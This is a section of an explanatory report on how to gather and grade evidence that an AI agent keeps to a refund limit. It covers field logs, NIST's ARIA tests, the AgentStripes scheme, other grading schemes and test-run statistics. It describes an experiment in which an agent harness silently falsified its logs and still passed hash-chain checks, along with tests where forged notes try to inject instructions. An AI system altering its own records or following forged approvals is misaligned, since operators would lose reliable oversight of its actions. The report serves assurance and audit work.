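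### Field evidence: real customers and real faults

A shop might start gathering field evidence by running the agent in shadow mode, where it receives real cases but employees still make the decisions. The shop might then let the agent pay small refunds before putting it into full service. The evidence includes the payment ledger, the chats, the complaints and the guard's log.

Real use brings cases that no tester has scripted. Customers send photographs, switch languages halfway through, or reply to a message from three weeks ago. Tuan and Sanyal report running an agent in shadow mode to screen new customers at a Vietnamese bank. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, until a simulated test flagged a faulty rule that removed the accents from Vietnamese names. They give no further details, so this is more an illustration than a finding,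 but it is a plausible example of a fault that English-language test names would never trigger.

Like the payment guard's five trouble-free years among human clerks, a clean month in the field is weak evidence if no customer tested the limit. If the guard blocked every attempt to overpay, the ledger doesn't show whether the agent tried twice or 2,000 times. The shop also finds a violation only after the money has left.

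The records may also be wrong. An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the loop and calls the tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Operators sometimes protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so later edits are visible. Dai and colleagues made one harness falsify its log as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in another 14. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

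Logs can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. It rejected replies that contained several tool calls or an invalid one, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

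Careful reading often misses altered records. The researchers also altered 115 records in one place each. One language model detected 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Comparing the harness's log with a second record worked much better. The researchers kept their own ledger of the traffic between the harness, the model and the tools. In one set of runs, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. These were coding tasks in a laboratory, and many businesses would have to build such a ledger first, but the payment provider already keeps one for refunds.

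Someone still has to compare the two records. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. Other people could use the account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple measure of how complete a log is:

C = M / N

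N is the number of events that should appear in the log, and M is the number of those that do. If the provider's ledger shows 500 refunds by the agent and the agent's log contains 490 of them, C is 98%. N has to come from a source independent of the agent's log, because otherwise missing refunds would be left out of both numbers and C would always be 100%. Even with an independent source, a C of 100% wouldn't rule out payments by a route that neither record covers. Brömme also warns that a recorded approval doesn't show that the employee understood what they were approving.

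### What NIST's three kinds of test found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has applied several kinds of test to the same AI applications through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three layers: model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to put the application under stress, and field testing to investigate how people normally use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. All seven were chatbots that gave information, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that act through tools.

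The chatbots were meant to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal, or plan a trip. Spoilers stood in for secrets that an application must not reveal. In model testing, each chatbot received a short fixed list of prompts. Red teamers tried to break its rules, and field testers used it for an ordinary purpose of their own choosing. NIST (2025) published example scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

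| Layer | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The riskiest layer is different for each application. If the developer of A had used only the fixed prompts, it would have reported a score of 0.72 and missed most of what the red teamers found. C got by far its worst score on its eight fixed prompts, which included a nut allergy, a coeliac guest and a request for meat "the more raw, the better". Field testers planned meals around their own needs and preferences, which were probably less hazardous on average.

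B scored worst in field testing because of the testers' answers about how helpful, complete and satisfying the information was. Those answers produced middling risk scores of 5, which raised the total, while their answers about whether B had revealed spoilers produced a score of 0. Separate annotators judged from the transcripts whether B had broken its rules, and on that question red teaming scored 5.40, model testing 5.00 and field testing only 3.26. For a claim like the refund limit, the red-teaming result would matter more than the users' disappointment, even though field testing had the higher overall score.

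The scores are rough. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each had a different task. According to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which explains the scoring method, the method doesn't yet account for measurement uncertainty and is therefore better suited to describing applications than to ranking them. In 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgements, the annotators said they couldn't determine whether an application had broken a rule, even though they had the whole conversation in front of them.

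ARIA's field testing is also not field evidence in the full sense. The testers were real people, but they followed instructions such as "Suppose you want to plan some upcoming travel" and didn't have to take the trip. NIST calls these "pseudo-real world conditions". An equivalent test of the refund agent would have volunteers ask for refunds on invented orders. They might phrase their requests as customers do, but they would have no money at stake and little reason to forge an approval.

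A related exercise shows how strong evidence can become a mere declaration to outsiders when the results aren't published. In October 2024, red teamers attacked systems belonging to four owners at a security conference in Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that the organisers chose the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot. They found 139 new ways to break the systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, but the government never published the results. Outsiders know the number, but they can't check how serious the flaws were or whether the owners have fixed them.

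### Proof on top, or field use on top?

Tuan and Sanyal rank methods of checking an agent on a five-level "verification spectrum" with mathematical proof at the top. Simulation is at the bottom because it offers statistical confidence without a guarantee.

| Level | Method | What it offers | A possible use for the refund limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Simulation | Statistical coverage | 2,000 chats with a dummy payment system |
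| V2 | Probabilistic model checking | A bound on the probability of a violation | A calculation from a model of how likely the agent is to take each step |
| V3 | Runtime monitor | Enforcement while the agent works | A guard that adds up refunds and blocks the excess |
| V4 | Bounded model checking | Proof for runs up to a fixed length | Every possible sequence of up to 20 payment requests |
| V5 | Theorem proving | Proof for runs of any length | Every possible sequence of payment requests |

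Their pilot tested only ways of writing scenarios for simulation, so the higher levels remain a proposal. They acknowledge that ordinary model checking needs well-defined rules for how a system moves from one state to the next, which language-model agents don't have. An engineer could probably prove something about the guard but not about the whole agent. The runtime monitor also doesn't fit neatly among the levels, because it is a safeguard as well as a check. If it detects a refund only after the money has left, it can raise an alarm but can't prevent the violation.

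RAIL orders the evidence differently, in nine levels that run from paper studies and synthetic experiments, through tests on real data and operational pilots, to monitored production. A mathematical proof that nobody has tested in practice would rank near the bottom. Naik and colleagues also rank evidence from runs above evidence from code, except for three capabilities, such as documented releases, where the code or configuration is itself the evidence.

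The two orderings differ because the verification spectrum ranks methods by how many of the possible runs a result covers, while RAIL ranks them by how close the setting was to real use. A proof about the payment guard covers even refunds that nobody has requested yet, whereas a month of live payments covers only the refunds that customers requested. But the proof depends on an accurate description of the system, and the evidence from live payments does not.

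The proof and the accounts can therefore each miss problems that the other would reveal. Suppose the shop gives the agent a new tool that issues store credit, and the tool bypasses the guard. The proof about the guard remains correct, but the agent starts giving customers £150 in credit. The shop's accounts would show this within days. Suppose instead that the guard accepts an approval meant for a different order. If nobody tries this during the month, the accounts will show no sign of the error. An engineer who attempts the proof would find it, provided the specification requires approvals to match their orders.

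These kinds of evidence do not need a single permanent ranking. *System-level verification*, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's guidance on robots and autonomous systems, treats real-world testing and simulation as the main sources of evidence and formal verification as an alternative. It asks developers to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of each and does not rank them.

### Matching the method to the property

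Yang and colleagues turn this into a rule called the Evidence Sufficiency Principle. An assessment is valid only if it can produce enough evidence of the kind that the property requires. Repeating a method that produces the wrong kind of evidence doesn't help. They distinguish four kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | How an examiner gets it | A question it could answer about the refund agent |
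|---|---|---|
| Signature | Recognise a known pattern from outside | Does the shop run a software version with a published flaw? |
| Semantic | Reason about code, settings or tool descriptions | Does the guard add up the payments on an order? |
| Behavioural | Interact with the running agent | Can a forged note make the agent request £140? |
| Statistical | Combine the results of many attacks | How often do forged notes succeed? |

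The kinds run from the most deterministic to the least. Yang and colleagues recommend the method that takes the least effort and can still establish the property, rather than always preferring the last kind. To find out whether the guard adds up payments, an examiner should read its code, because querying the agent a thousand times would be slower and less conclusive. To find out how often forged notes succeed, the examiner has to run the agent, because reading code can't establish how a language model will respond to them.

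Yang and colleagues argue for the principle with examples but don't test it experimentally. The principle is sensible but needs two qualifications. The first is that they wrote it for people looking for weaknesses. One unapproved refund of £140 contradicts the shop's claim, whatever method exposes it. But supporting the claim takes evidence about every payment the agent could make, which is why the guard's code matters so much.

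The other qualification is that partial evidence still has some value. Two thousand clean runs with forged notes can't establish "never", but they make a high failure rate unlikely. A strict reading of the principle would dismiss them as invalid, so a better test is whether the result would probably have been different if the claim were false. These runs pass that test, because an agent that often accepted forged notes would have paid out at least once. The same number of runs with polite customers asking for £20 would fail it, because an agent with no limit would have produced the same clean ledger.

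## How do the grading schemes proposed for AI agents work?

The schemes proposed for AI agents in 2025 and 2026 grade different things. AgentStripes, by Naik and colleagues, grades an agent's safeguards together with the evidence for them. Others grade a bank's claim about one deployment, an agent's test results on one task, or the audit of a whole AI company.

AgentStripes deserves the most detail because anyone can follow its arithmetic and its developers measured how often its levels change when the assessment is repeated. They found no such measurement reported for any other maturity model for agents.

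### Forty capabilities, each with its own evidence

Naik and colleagues, who mostly work at the company Algen.AI in Bengaluru, published AgentStripes in October 2026. An assessment covers one released version of one agent and gives it 0 to 7 stripes. The rating is a lower bound, because the release may have better safeguards than the assessor saw evidence of.

The assessor rates each of 40 capabilities, grouped into 12 areas, as 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong). The capabilities range from limits on how long a run can continue to a way for outsiders to report security problems. Each capability also has a fixed weight of 3, 2 or 1, depending on how much harm a weakness in it could cause.

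For the refund agent, the most important capability is "consequential actions controlled". It requires that actions with real-world effects either wait for a person's approval or be constrained in some other way that stops a mistake from doing serious harm. A payment system that enforces the £100 limit could earn a high rating for this capability.

The assessor grades the evidence for each rating separately, and each grade earns a credit between 0 and 1.

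| Evidence level | Source | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The assessor could not judge the capability | 0.00 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 (0.90 for three capabilities) |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can run again | 0.95 |
| E5a | Runs in the assessor's sandbox | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by a third party independent of the developer and the assessor | 1.00 |

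E1 is declared evidence, E2 is static evidence, and E3 and above are evidence from running the agent. There is no level for field evidence. A month of live refunds would probably not count as E3, because the scheme accepts runs only if they include particular kinds of scenario, each repeated several times.

E5a and E5b earn the same credit because the credit depends on how strongly someone checked the capability. Who did the checking matters only for the seventh stripe.

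### From ratings to a score

The assessor first combines the rating *r* and the evidence credit *e* of each capability:

c = (r / 3) × e

The overall score *S* is the average of these results, weighted by severity *w*, on a scale from 0 to 100:

S = 100 × Σ(w × c) / Σw

Every 12.5 points earn one stripe, up to seven. Here is the calculation for the refund agent with only five capabilities and invented ratings.

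| Capability | Weight w | Rating r | Evidence | c | w × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions controlled | 3 | 3 | E2, code | 0.700 | 2.10 |
| Runs bounded | 3 | 2 | E2, code | 0.467 | 1.40 |
| Runs traceable | 2 | 3 | E1, documentation | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Automated tests | 2 | 1 | E2, code | 0.233 | 0.47 |
| Purpose documented | 1 | 2 | E1, documentation | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| Total | 11 | | | | 5.30 |

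The score is 100 × 5.30 / 11, or 48.2, which earns three stripes. If the developer submits acceptable runs for the first two capabilities without changing the agent, their credit rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and the score rises to 55.0, which earns four stripes.

Because the scheme multiplies the rating by the credit, a strong mechanism that exists only in the documentation earns more (0.50) than an adequate mechanism in the code (0.47). A developer can therefore raise the score by describing safeguards that it never built. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the ratings and evidence levels separately.

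A more worrying rule for the refund agent is that the scheme counts nine "emerging" capabilities only if they raise the score, because its developers judged that these practices weren't yet common. One of them is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. A shop whose refund tool accepts £5,000 when the agent needs only £100 would not score lower for it. The next version of the scheme will count least privilege normally.

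### Why code alone earns at most two stripes

Three gates can keep an agent below the level its score would otherwise give it. The basics gate requires a rating of at least 1 on each of four capabilities. The documentation must explain the agent's purpose, other people must be able to run the agent, its tools must have clear descriptions, and its published files must not contain passwords or keys.

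The safety gate requires a rating of at least 2 for each of six capabilities. The agent must protect secrets, limit its runs, report failures, separate untrusted input from instructions, control consequential actions, and run any generated code in isolation. The demonstration gate then requires evidence from runs for all of these except protecting secrets.

| Stripes | Minimum score | Additional requirement |
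|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 12.5 | All four basics rated 1 or more |
| 2 | 25 | All applicable safety capabilities rated 2 or more |
| 3 and 4 | 37.5 and 50 | Every safety behaviour shown in the developer's runs (E3) |
| 5 and 6 | 62.5 and 75 | Every safety behaviour shown in a suite that others can run again (E4) or the assessor's sandbox (E5a) |
| 7 | 87.5 | Every safety behaviour shown in independent tests (E5b) |

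An agent's final level is the number of stripes its score earns or the limit set by the strictest gate, whichever is lower. The refund agent in the example above earned three stripes with 48.2 points, but it gets two because its evidence stopped at code. Naik and colleagues also scored an imaginary agent rated 3 on every established capability, with code as the evidence for each. It scores 71.4, enough for five stripes, but the demonstration gate still limits it to two.

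The reason given for the gate is that code can contain a safeguard that doesn't work in practice. For example, the approval step may be in the code while a setting switches it off in production, and only a run would show this. That is a good reason to ask for runs, but the gate also applies where code is the better evidence, such as for a refund limit that the payment system enforces. Even a thorough examination of that code earns at most two stripes.

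To test how the agent handles untrusted input, the tester must use at least 20 attacks from a published suite that the developer hasn't seen, and none may trigger a consequential action. To test how it reports failures, the tester injects at least ten faults, such as a refund tool that stops responding, and checks that the agent tells the user what it did and didn't do. The agent must reach every consequential tool in at least one scenario. The tester repeats each scenario at least five times, and a single failure is enough to fail. The next section discusses how much five repetitions can prove statistically.

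A developer could also fake its runs. The scheme therefore ties the records to the assessed version of the code, and the assessor repeats a random sample of the runs where possible. A developer whose forgery goes undetected can still earn at most four stripes, because the fifth requires runs that others can repeat or runs in the assessor's own sandbox.

At the lower levels, the gates can give a poorly tested agent more stripes than one whose failures were found in testing. Nobody had properly tested Agent A, which had little more than a page of documentation, while Agent B broke the refund limit in 40 of 2,000 laboratory runs. If A's documentation convincingly described an adequate version of all 40 capabilities, A would score 33, pass the first two gates and get two stripes. An assessor who saw B's failures would probably rate its control of consequential actions below 2, and the safety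 gate would then limit B to one stripe.

Naik and colleagues plan to close this gap by requiring at least code evidence for every gate capability except the documented purpose. They also plan to change what counts as separating untrusted input. An agent can currently get a 2 for passing outside text to the model as data rather than as instructions. A forged note from the shop's manager would also arrive as data, so a 2 doesn't show that the agent would resist it.

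### A trial on 30 public repositories

Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 popular open-source agents written mainly in Python. The sample contained 12 applications for particular tasks, seven frameworks for building agents, six agents for coding or operating a computer, and five for business or specialist use. The assessment used only code and documentation, so no agent could get more than two stripes.

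Automatic scanners first searched the files for facts such as exposed keys. Three language-model judges then rated each agent. Nearly all the judges were instances of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge received a dossier of at most 90,000 characters and had to support its ratings with quotations. A program confirmed that 99% of the quotations existed in the files, but nobody has yet checked whether they support the ratings. The final rating was the median of the judges' ratings.

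The judges had to abstain if a safeguard might be in a file they hadn't seen. If fewer than two judges gave an acceptable rating for a gate capability, the scheme reported a range of levels instead of counting the capability as absent.

Eighteen agents received a definite level, 17 of them at one stripe and one at two. The other 12 were undetermined, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. These 12 results reflect gaps in the dossiers more than the agents themselves. For each of the 22 missing ratings for gate capabilities, the judges named material that was in the release but not in their dossier. This was a code or data file in 19 cases and part of the introductory document beyond the 6,000-character limit in the other three.

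The judges gave most of the agents with one stripe low ratings for safeguards, often for the isolation of generated code (16 agents) and the control of consequential actions (15 agents). Six of the seven frameworks failed the safety gate, three of them only because a safeguard was available but off by default. For example, LangGraph lets developers add an approval step but doesn't switch it on by default. A shop that builds its refund agent on such a framework could enable the safeguard and get a better result for its own release.

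The basics gate was easier to pass than it looks. Of the 22 agents that passed, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one of the four basics. For many of them, the evidence that other people could run the agent was a set of instructions the assessors hadn't tried.

### Would another assessment give the same level?

A second panel of judges received the same dossiers for all 30 agents and gave 27 of them the same level as the first panel had. In a smaller comparison, all eight agents kept the same level. So the scheme is fairly repeatable when the evidence is fixed, at least among judges from one family of models.

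The levels were much less stable when the evidence changed. Naik and colleagues compared two assessments of 22 agents in which most of the dossiers differed because the software had selected different files. The two assessments gave the same level to only 11 of the agents. Agreement was 0.09 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.79 for the 30 agents with fixed dossiers.

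The judges changed along with the dossiers, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. But changing only the judges made little difference in the other two comparisons, which suggests the dossiers were the cause. Another experiment supports this, in which the researchers began nine agents' dossiers with files whose names suggested a safeguard. This changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, whereas changing the judges on the same dossiers had changed only six. However, none of the nine agents' final levels changed.

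The individual ratings still agreed well across the 22 pairs, but the agreement statistic includes only capabilities that both panels rated. If one panel abstains because a file is missing, the statistic omits that capability, even though the abstention can still change the agent's level through a gate. Levels can therefore be unstable even when agreement between judges is high.

The gates decide an agent's final level, and the scoring formula makes almost no difference while the evidence goes no further than code. The researchers varied the weights, credits and width of a stripe at random 2,000 times, and no variation changed more than one agent's final level. When they lowered the rating required by the safety gate from 2 to 1, the levels of 13 agents changed.

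None of these settings is calibrated. Naik and colleagues chose them by their own judgement, without outside experts, and revised the software and rules after seeing results from the same 30 agents. Under the earlier rules, which ignored missing gate ratings, 26 agents had one stripe, four had two and none had zero. The scheme's developers ran the trial themselves and used no human raters.

There is also no evidence yet that agents with more stripes fail less often. The researchers propose to test this by injecting faults and attacks into a new sample of agents, with independent assessors who don't know the agents' levels. Until then, AgentStripes is probably most useful as a checklist. A developer can act on the finding that generated code runs without isolation, even if the number of stripes is unreliable.

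### Three levels for a claim about one deployment

Hsu and colleagues propose the Agent Reliability Profile for financial firms. A firm states the conditions under which its agent works reliably, and a level indicates how the firm supported that claim. The profile has no overall score.

At Level 1, "asserted", software compiles a profile from the firm's documents and settings, without anyone running the agent, and a named owner signs it. Hsu and colleagues summarise what such a profile may claim as "This is what we believe we have deployed". The profile combines declared and static evidence and can record conflicts between them, such as a policy that says an agent can only read data when its credentials also let it write.

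For Level 2, "validated", the firm runs its own tests, which include requests outside the agent's operating domain and attempts to make it perform prohibited actions. For Level 3, "verified", a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests and signs the report.

The tests also cover the people who approve the agent's actions. A tester can insert an incorrect proposal among the ordinary ones, block it from taking effect, and see whether the reviewer notices. For the refund agent, the shop might insert a proposal to refund £140 on a £40 order.

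A profile has a separate level for each of four parts of the claim: the agent's autonomy, its operating domain, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The headline level is the lowest of the four. Suppose an outside laboratory tests the refund agent's permitted actions and its guard (Level 3 for each), the shop tests the operating domain (Level 2), and the claim about human approval rests only on a policy document (Level 1). The headline level is then Level 1.

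This rule prevents a firm from advertising the laboratory's work while hiding the untested approval step. But it also gives the same headline to an agent that nobody has run, so a buyer needs to see all four levels. The buyer should check the autonomy level especially carefully, because even an independent assessor needs the firm's own approval logs to tell whether people are really reviewing the agent's actions.

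Hsu and colleagues treat comparisons between firms separately from the three levels. To earn a "benchmarked" flag, an agent has to run in a shared test environment with hidden scenarios that change over time. An independent assessor runs the tests. Two banks can then compare their results, which they can't do with tests that each bank designed for its own systems.

The shared environment differs from both banks' real systems, so a benchmark result isn't automatically better evidence about either deployment. The flag is therefore separate rather than a fourth level. An agent might do well in the shared environment and still pay too much at one bank because that bank gave it broader permissions. The profile would show the benchmark result, but the headline level would stay the same.

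Independently testing every agent would be expensive for firms that have many. BNY, one of the banks that Hsu and colleagues discuss, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. The proposal therefore lets a platform have its own profile. An assessor could verify once that the platform prevents any agent from moving money without approval, and the individual agents could then stay at Level 1. A single agent that got around this limit would void the platform's claim and every profile that relied on it.

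The proposal is a working draft that its developers circulated for comment in September 2026. It leaves some technical work for later, including defining exactly which system a benchmark tests.

### Levels that rise with performance

MLCommons, a consortium best known for AI benchmarks, sponsors the Agent Reliability Profile. It has also proposed a ladder that grades something different, an agent's performance on one task, such as managing retail orders. In *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), an agent moves up by doing well on successive tests for that task. The examples in the last column apply the levels to the refund agent.

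| Level | What the agent should show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, research grade | It may be able to do the task | It does well on an academic benchmark for online shops |
| R1, capable | It does the task correctly in usual circumstances | It pays a valid £40 refund |
| R2, bounded | It stays within its intended tasks | It declines to negotiate with a supplier |
| R3, confidential, controlled and robust | It protects private data, seeks consent for serious actions and copes with unusual cases | It asks for approval of £140 and doesn't pay twice when a confirmation is missing |
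| R4, secure | It resists attackers and misuse | It rejects a forged approval |
| R5, reliable | It meets the remaining requirements, such as explaining its actions and being predictable | It explains why it refused a refund |

The three properties at R3 can be tested in parallel. The other levels are ordered for practical reasons. Few buyers care whether an agent resists attacks if it can't do the task, so MLCommons would build the expensive tests for a higher level only after some agent had passed the level below. This saves work, but a buyer has to remember what remains untested. A refund agent at R3 might keep to the limit with honest customers but pay someone who forges an approval, because forgeries aren't tested until R4.

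These levels mostly measure performance. An agent at R4 does more things well than an agent at R2, but its higher level doesn't mean someone checked each property more rigorously. A low level is also ambiguous. An agent may stay at R0 because it performs badly or because nobody has built the R1 test for its task.

The step from R0 to R1 is different because the quality of the test rises as well. McGregor and colleagues argue that research benchmarks can show that agents are not ready for real use, but not that they are ready. If no agent can handle a simplified airline-booking test, none is ready to handle real bookings. But an agent that passes may have exploited some quirk of the test. In one of their invented examples, a developer trains an inventory agent on the research benchmark. The agent does well on that benchmark but fails the R1 test, which MLCommons would design and maintain specifically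 to inform buyers.

The first results, from December 2025, cover four tasks at R0: booking flights, managing retail orders, supporting mobile-phone customers and running a vending-machine business. In the retail test, which is close to the refund agent's job, the agent handles cancellations, returns and exchanges for a simulated shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and must follow the shop's rules. For this test and two of the others, McGregor and colleagues reported how often agents succeeded in four consecutive runs.

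No task had moved on to R1. Performance on the vending-machine task was perhaps good enough, but the researchers wanted to examine it more closely first. They also knew of no benchmark that met their requirements for any level above R0. R1 to R5 were therefore a plan for future tests, and the results are little evidence of whether the ladder would help a buyer choose a safer agent.

### Auditing the developer

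A shop that builds its refund agent on a commercial model also depends on the company that trained the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for outside audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. Auditors would use a company's unpublished information to verify its claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with relevant standards.

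AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. At the higher levels, the auditors get more access, follow the company for longer and take less on trust. AAL-4 involves continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The highest levels would need some technical methods that have yet to be developed.

The AAL scheme is the closest in this section to an assurance level in the strict sense, because a higher level means a more thorough audit, not necessarily a safer developer. An AAL-3 audit could reveal serious problems that an AAL-1 audit would miss. The level also applies to the audit of the developer, so it doesn't carry over to the shop. Auditors might confirm everything the developer says about its model and never learn that the shop's refund tool has no limit.

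### A four-point rating based on interviews

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from January 2026 that relies more on interviewing people than on testing the software. The assessor identifies who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, interviews them, and rates the system's adherence to good practice on a four-point scale. The final report follows a template based on assurance reports in accounting.

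The method could reveal problems that a test suite would miss. For example, an interviewer might learn that the shop's finance team believes customer service approves large refunds, while customer service believes finance does. But an interview is declared evidence even when an independent assessor conducts it, so the assessor would still have to check the answers against records. A higher rating on the four-point scale means better practice, so the rating doesn't show how strongly anyone checked that practice.

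The researchers tried the prototype on two systems: a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing resources. They also interviewed experts about the method, and they report early evidence that it is sound, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. Two cases are enough to show that assessors can carry out the process, but not whether different assessors would give the same ratings. The cases also provide little evidence about agents that act by themselves.

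### A certificate without levels

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines standards, audits and insurance. An agent either meets the requirements and gets a certificate or it doesn't. This is easy for a buyer to understand, but the certificate alone doesn't show whether the agent passed barely or comfortably. As with a Common Criteria certificate, the buyer also needs to know which functions the assessment covered.

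The company's incentives are open to criticism because it benefits when more developers seek certification, and a lenient standard would attract more of them. Its founders argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (Kvist, Dattani and Wang, 2025) that insurance gives an underwriter a reason to be strict. An insurer that misjudges an agent has to pay for the damage, whereas an ordinary auditor may lose nothing.

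The argument is reasonable for insured failures that cost more than the customer's deductible, but weaker for small or excluded losses. If the refund agent occasionally makes an unapproved payment of £120, the shop will probably bear the loss itself, and the insurer will have little financial reason to care whether the certificate was correct.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it grades | What rises with the level | Validation so far |
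|---|---|---|---|
| AgentStripes | The safeguards of one released version and the evidence for them | Quality of the safeguards and method of checking; independence at the seventh stripe | 30 repositories, without evidence from runs; levels repeatable only when the evidence was fixed; no link to failure rates |
| Agent Reliability Profile | A claim about one deployment | Method from Level 1 to 2, independence from 2 to 3 | Working draft for comment |
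| AAL-1 to AAL-4 | The audit of a frontier AI developer | Access, duration and resistance to deception | Proposal; the highest levels need further technical work |
| MLCommons R0 to R5 | An agent's results on one task | Performance; also the quality of the test from R0 to R1 | Four tasks at R0, none at R1 by December 2025 |
| Third-party assurance prototype | A system's adherence to good practice | Quality of practice, on four points | Two systems and interviews with experts |
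| AIUC-1 | An agent's compliance with a list of requirements | Nothing, because the result is pass or fail | A commercial certificate; the insurance argument is about incentives and doesn't validate the tests |

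## How many test runs does a claim about a stochastic agent need?

AgentStripes calls for at least five clean runs of each scenario. A refund agent that passes a scenario five times out of five could still plausibly fail it 45% of the time. A tester can calculate how high the failure rate could be after a given number of clean runs, and therefore how many runs a claim needs, but no number of clean runs proves that an agent never breaks its limit.

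### The limit after a clean test

Suppose the refund agent breaks the £100 limit with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in another. The probability that *n* runs are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* were 0.1, a series of 29 clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time. Someone who sees 29 clean runs therefore has good reason to think that *p* is lower than 0.1. The 95% upper limit is the failure probability at which a clean test would have had a chance of exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

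p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs the limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

Agent B broke the limit in 40 of 2,000 runs, so its failure rate is probably between 1.4% and 2.7%, if those runs were independent. The buyer of Agent A knows much less. By the formula, Agent A's ten clean conversations only put an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate, so it might never fail or might fail ten times as often as Agent B.

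The table gives the number of runs needed to show that the failure probability is below the upper limit of each SIL band for on-demand functions.

| Failure probability below | Upper edge of | Runs with no failure (95%) | Runs with one failure (95%) | Runs with no failure (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 46 | 44 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
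| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 46,050 |

Annex D of IEC 61508 part 7 covers this method for software that already has a record of use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, found the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and wrote a replacement. Their numbers are rounded versions of those above, from 30 failure-free demands for SIL 1 to 30,000 for SIL 4 at 95% confidence. They report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their service records and read off a SIL, which generally doesn't work because the mathematical assumptions don't hold.

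For example, the failure probability has to stay constant, and the software has to start each run from a known state. A tester can ensure a known state by wiping the refund agent's memory between runs. Keeping the failure probability constant is harder if the shop rents its model from a provider that can change it without notice.

Test inputs must also have the same distribution as the inputs in later use. *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, describes the annex's model as requiring uniformly distributed inputs. That condition is right only if the inputs in service are uniform too. If most of a shop's customers ask for £20, most customers in the test must also ask for £20 for the test to show how often the agent will fail overall.

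Ladkin and Littlewood also require the program to be deterministic, and a language-model agent is not. This is probably the least serious obstacle. In their account, the software always responds to a given input in the same way, and the randomness comes from which input arrives next. An agent adds its own random draws, but a tester can treat those as one more random input. The formula still holds if the runs are independent and the overall failure probability is constant.

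Even an agent that meets the claim may fail the test. An agent that fails on average once in 200 runs has a failure probability below 0.01, but it would get through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass only 74% of the time. The developer of an agent that barely meets the claim will probably need more runs.

### What one failure does to the count

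A single failure among the 299 runs raises the upper limit from 1.0% to 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the tester needs 473 runs in total, 58% more, with no further failures. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the number of tests needed when some fail astronomical. That is an exaggeration for one failure, at least for the rates in the table.

However, the tester must choose the rule in advance. Suppose the tester plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and only then decides to continue to 473. An agent with a failure probability of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the tester keeps extending the test after every failure, that probability rises further.

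If the developer repairs the agent after the failure, the old runs no longer count, because they tested a different configuration. The tester needs 299 new runs without a failure. Rerunning only the scenario that failed is not enough, because a changed prompt could make the agent worse in scenarios that it used to pass.

### Why 100 runs may count as only 20

Suppose the tester writes 20 scenarios with forged notes and runs each five times, and all 100 runs are clean. If the runs are independent, the upper limit on the failure probability is 3.0%. If the five runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, the tester has only 20 independent observations, and the limit is 13.9%.

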